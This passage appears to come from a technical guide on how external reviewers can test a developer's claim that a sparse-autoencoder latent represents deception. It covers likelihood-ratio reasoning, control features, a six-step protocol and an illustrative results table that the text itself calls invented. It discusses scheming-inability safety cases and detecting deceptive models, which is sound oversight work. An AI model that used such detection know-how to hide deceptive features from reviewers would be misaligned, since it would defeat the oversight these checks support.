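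A reviewer needs two results to refute an existence claim. First, the supplied direction fails the direct tests, meaning that it neither tracks the concept on new examples nor changes the model's behaviour more than random directions do. Second, no latent or small group of latents in the second dictionary matches the direction, in a check that has been shown to find comparable features.

Checking a feature claim takes both the direct tests and the search for a match in the second dictionary. A direction that fails the direct tests may still be a real feature with the wrong label. If it passes them but has no match, it may be a real feature that dictionaries rarely learn as a single latent.

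Testing control features strengthens a refutation more than adding seeds does. Suppose the reviewer trains five dictionaries, and 57 of 60 control features have a match in at least one of them. Comparable real features then fail to match in all five about 5% of the time, compared with 77% for accidents, so five failures have a likelihood ratio of about 0.06. This is much stronger evidence than the twenty failures in the first example, which had a ratio of 0.30, because the controls show that few features of this kind are unstable. The estimate is rough with only 60 controls, and the true miss rate could be as high as 14%, which would give a ratio of 0.18.

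If real features fail the direct tests 10% of the time and accidents fail them 60% of the time, failing those tests has a likelihood ratio of about 0.17. Together, the two failures have a ratio of about 0.01, which lowers a 50% probability that the feature is real to about 1%. This calculation assumes that the two failures are independent, so it may overstate the evidence, since a real feature that is rare and weak could fail both.

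Without controls, a reviewer could easily mistake a poor check for a refutation of the developer's claim. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* found that few latents were stable in Pythia-70M dictionaries with 256 active latents, so a failed match in a similar setup would be almost no evidence against the claim.

A refutation applies only to the direction the developer named. The developer may fairly reply that the model represents deception in another direction, or along a curve like those Bhalla and colleagues describe, but that is a new claim and needs its own test.

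### Published guidance on evidence

In 2025, Barrett and colleagues knew of no standardised guidelines for assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classifies mechanistic evidence, which explains a model's behaviour, as a separate type of evidence. It lists six core references for this type and more than twenty for evidence from tests and red-teaming.

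*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how outside reviewers applied Assurance 2.0 to Google DeepMind's published argument that a model was unable to scheme. They found new concerns that materially affected the argument's scope.

Seth and Sankarapu propose a more specific pilot for checking evidence from inside a model. The developer must state what the model reliably does in a given context, in a form the reviewer can test on new examples. Saying only that the model "has a deception feature" wouldn't qualify. The developer then supplies a linear probe, an experiment showing which components cause the behaviour, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. The reviewer reproduces all three in a secure computing environment, within a fixed compute budget, and publishes the outcome whatever it is.

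The pilot's rules would also suit a check that retrains a dictionary, though the pilot doesn't include one. The reviewer or an independent body sets the minimum thresholds, and the developer can't negotiate them down. The minimum AUROC for the probe is 0.95. OpenAI's "toxic persona" latent would meet that threshold when separating persona jailbreaks from ordinary instructions (0.96), but not when separating them from other jailbreaks (0.93). The comparison examples therefore need to be set in advance, along with the threshold.

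Seth and Sankarapu raise the objection that a reproducible probe or ablation might still be unrelated to the safety-relevant behaviour. They answer that agreement between different kinds of evidence is more reliable than any one kind. If the pilot can't make such evidence reproducible, they think governments should ask developers for narrower claims.

### A protocol for the check

The following protocol is a synthesis of this guidance and the SAE experiments, not an established standard.

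1. **Fix the claim and the match rule.** Before training, the reviewer writes down which kind of claim is at issue, the minimum cosine, firing correlation and similarity of effects, and what would count as a refutation. The method for pairing latents probably matters less. On GPT-2, nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching gave almost the same set of matched latents, with an overlap (IoU) of 0.978.

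2. **Run the direct tests** if the developer supplies the vector.

3. **Train several seeds, then change other settings.** About five seeds at the developer's settings are enough to make an accident very unlikely if the latent keeps matching. If all five fail, another fifteen probably won't settle the question. The remaining compute is better spent on other widths, text and sparsity levels.

4. **Include positive controls.** These should be features that the reviewer has good reason to think the model represents, with a similar frequency and strength to the one in the claim. Concepts that a probe detects well and that affect behaviour are good candidates. Other latents from the developer's dictionary are easier to collect, but some of them may be accidents.

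5. **Include negative controls.** The reviewer searches for matches among random directions with the same covariance as the activations, and in a copy of the second dictionary whose decoder vectors have all been turned by one random rotation. On Pythia-70M, no latent matched a rotated dictionary at 0.7. This control is fairly easy to pass, because the rotation also moves the latents out of the directions in which activations vary most.

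6. **Report direction, firing and effect separately**, for every run and with the results for the controls.

A reviewer can also create positive controls by adding known random vectors to the activations on chosen sets of tokens, such as every mention of certain towns. If these planted features are as common and as strong as the developer's feature, the share that each dictionary recovers directly measures the check's sensitivity. This share will probably overestimate sensitivity to natural features, because each planted feature has one fixed direction and doesn't overlap with related concepts as natural features do.

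Blinding would help when the match requires judgement, as it does for an absence claim. The person who reads the candidates' top texts should look for the control concepts and the claimed concept without knowing which is which.

The report should give the scores as well as the verdicts. Tajfar and Tajfar (2026) trained small dictionaries on synthetic data with known features in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*. At their threshold, 55% of the features changed between "recovered" and "not recovered" across three seeds, while the average cosine moved by at most 0.0054. The paper is an AI-assisted preprint and doesn't test language models, but the same problem would affect any latent close to a threshold.

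A finished report might contain these invented results for one "deception" latent:

| Changed from the developer's run | Best cosine | Firing correlation | Similarity of effects | Controls matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 55 of 60 |
| Seed | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 54 of 60 |
| Seed and text | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 50 of 60 |
| Seed and L0 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 12 of 60 |

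The first two runs make it very unlikely that the latent arose by chance. The dictionary trained on new text has a similar direction, but that direction fires on partly different passages and has a different effect. Most of the controls still matched in that run, so the reviewer should investigate how much the latent's behaviour depends on the developer's text. The reviewer can conclude little from the failure at the new L0, because most of the controls failed too.
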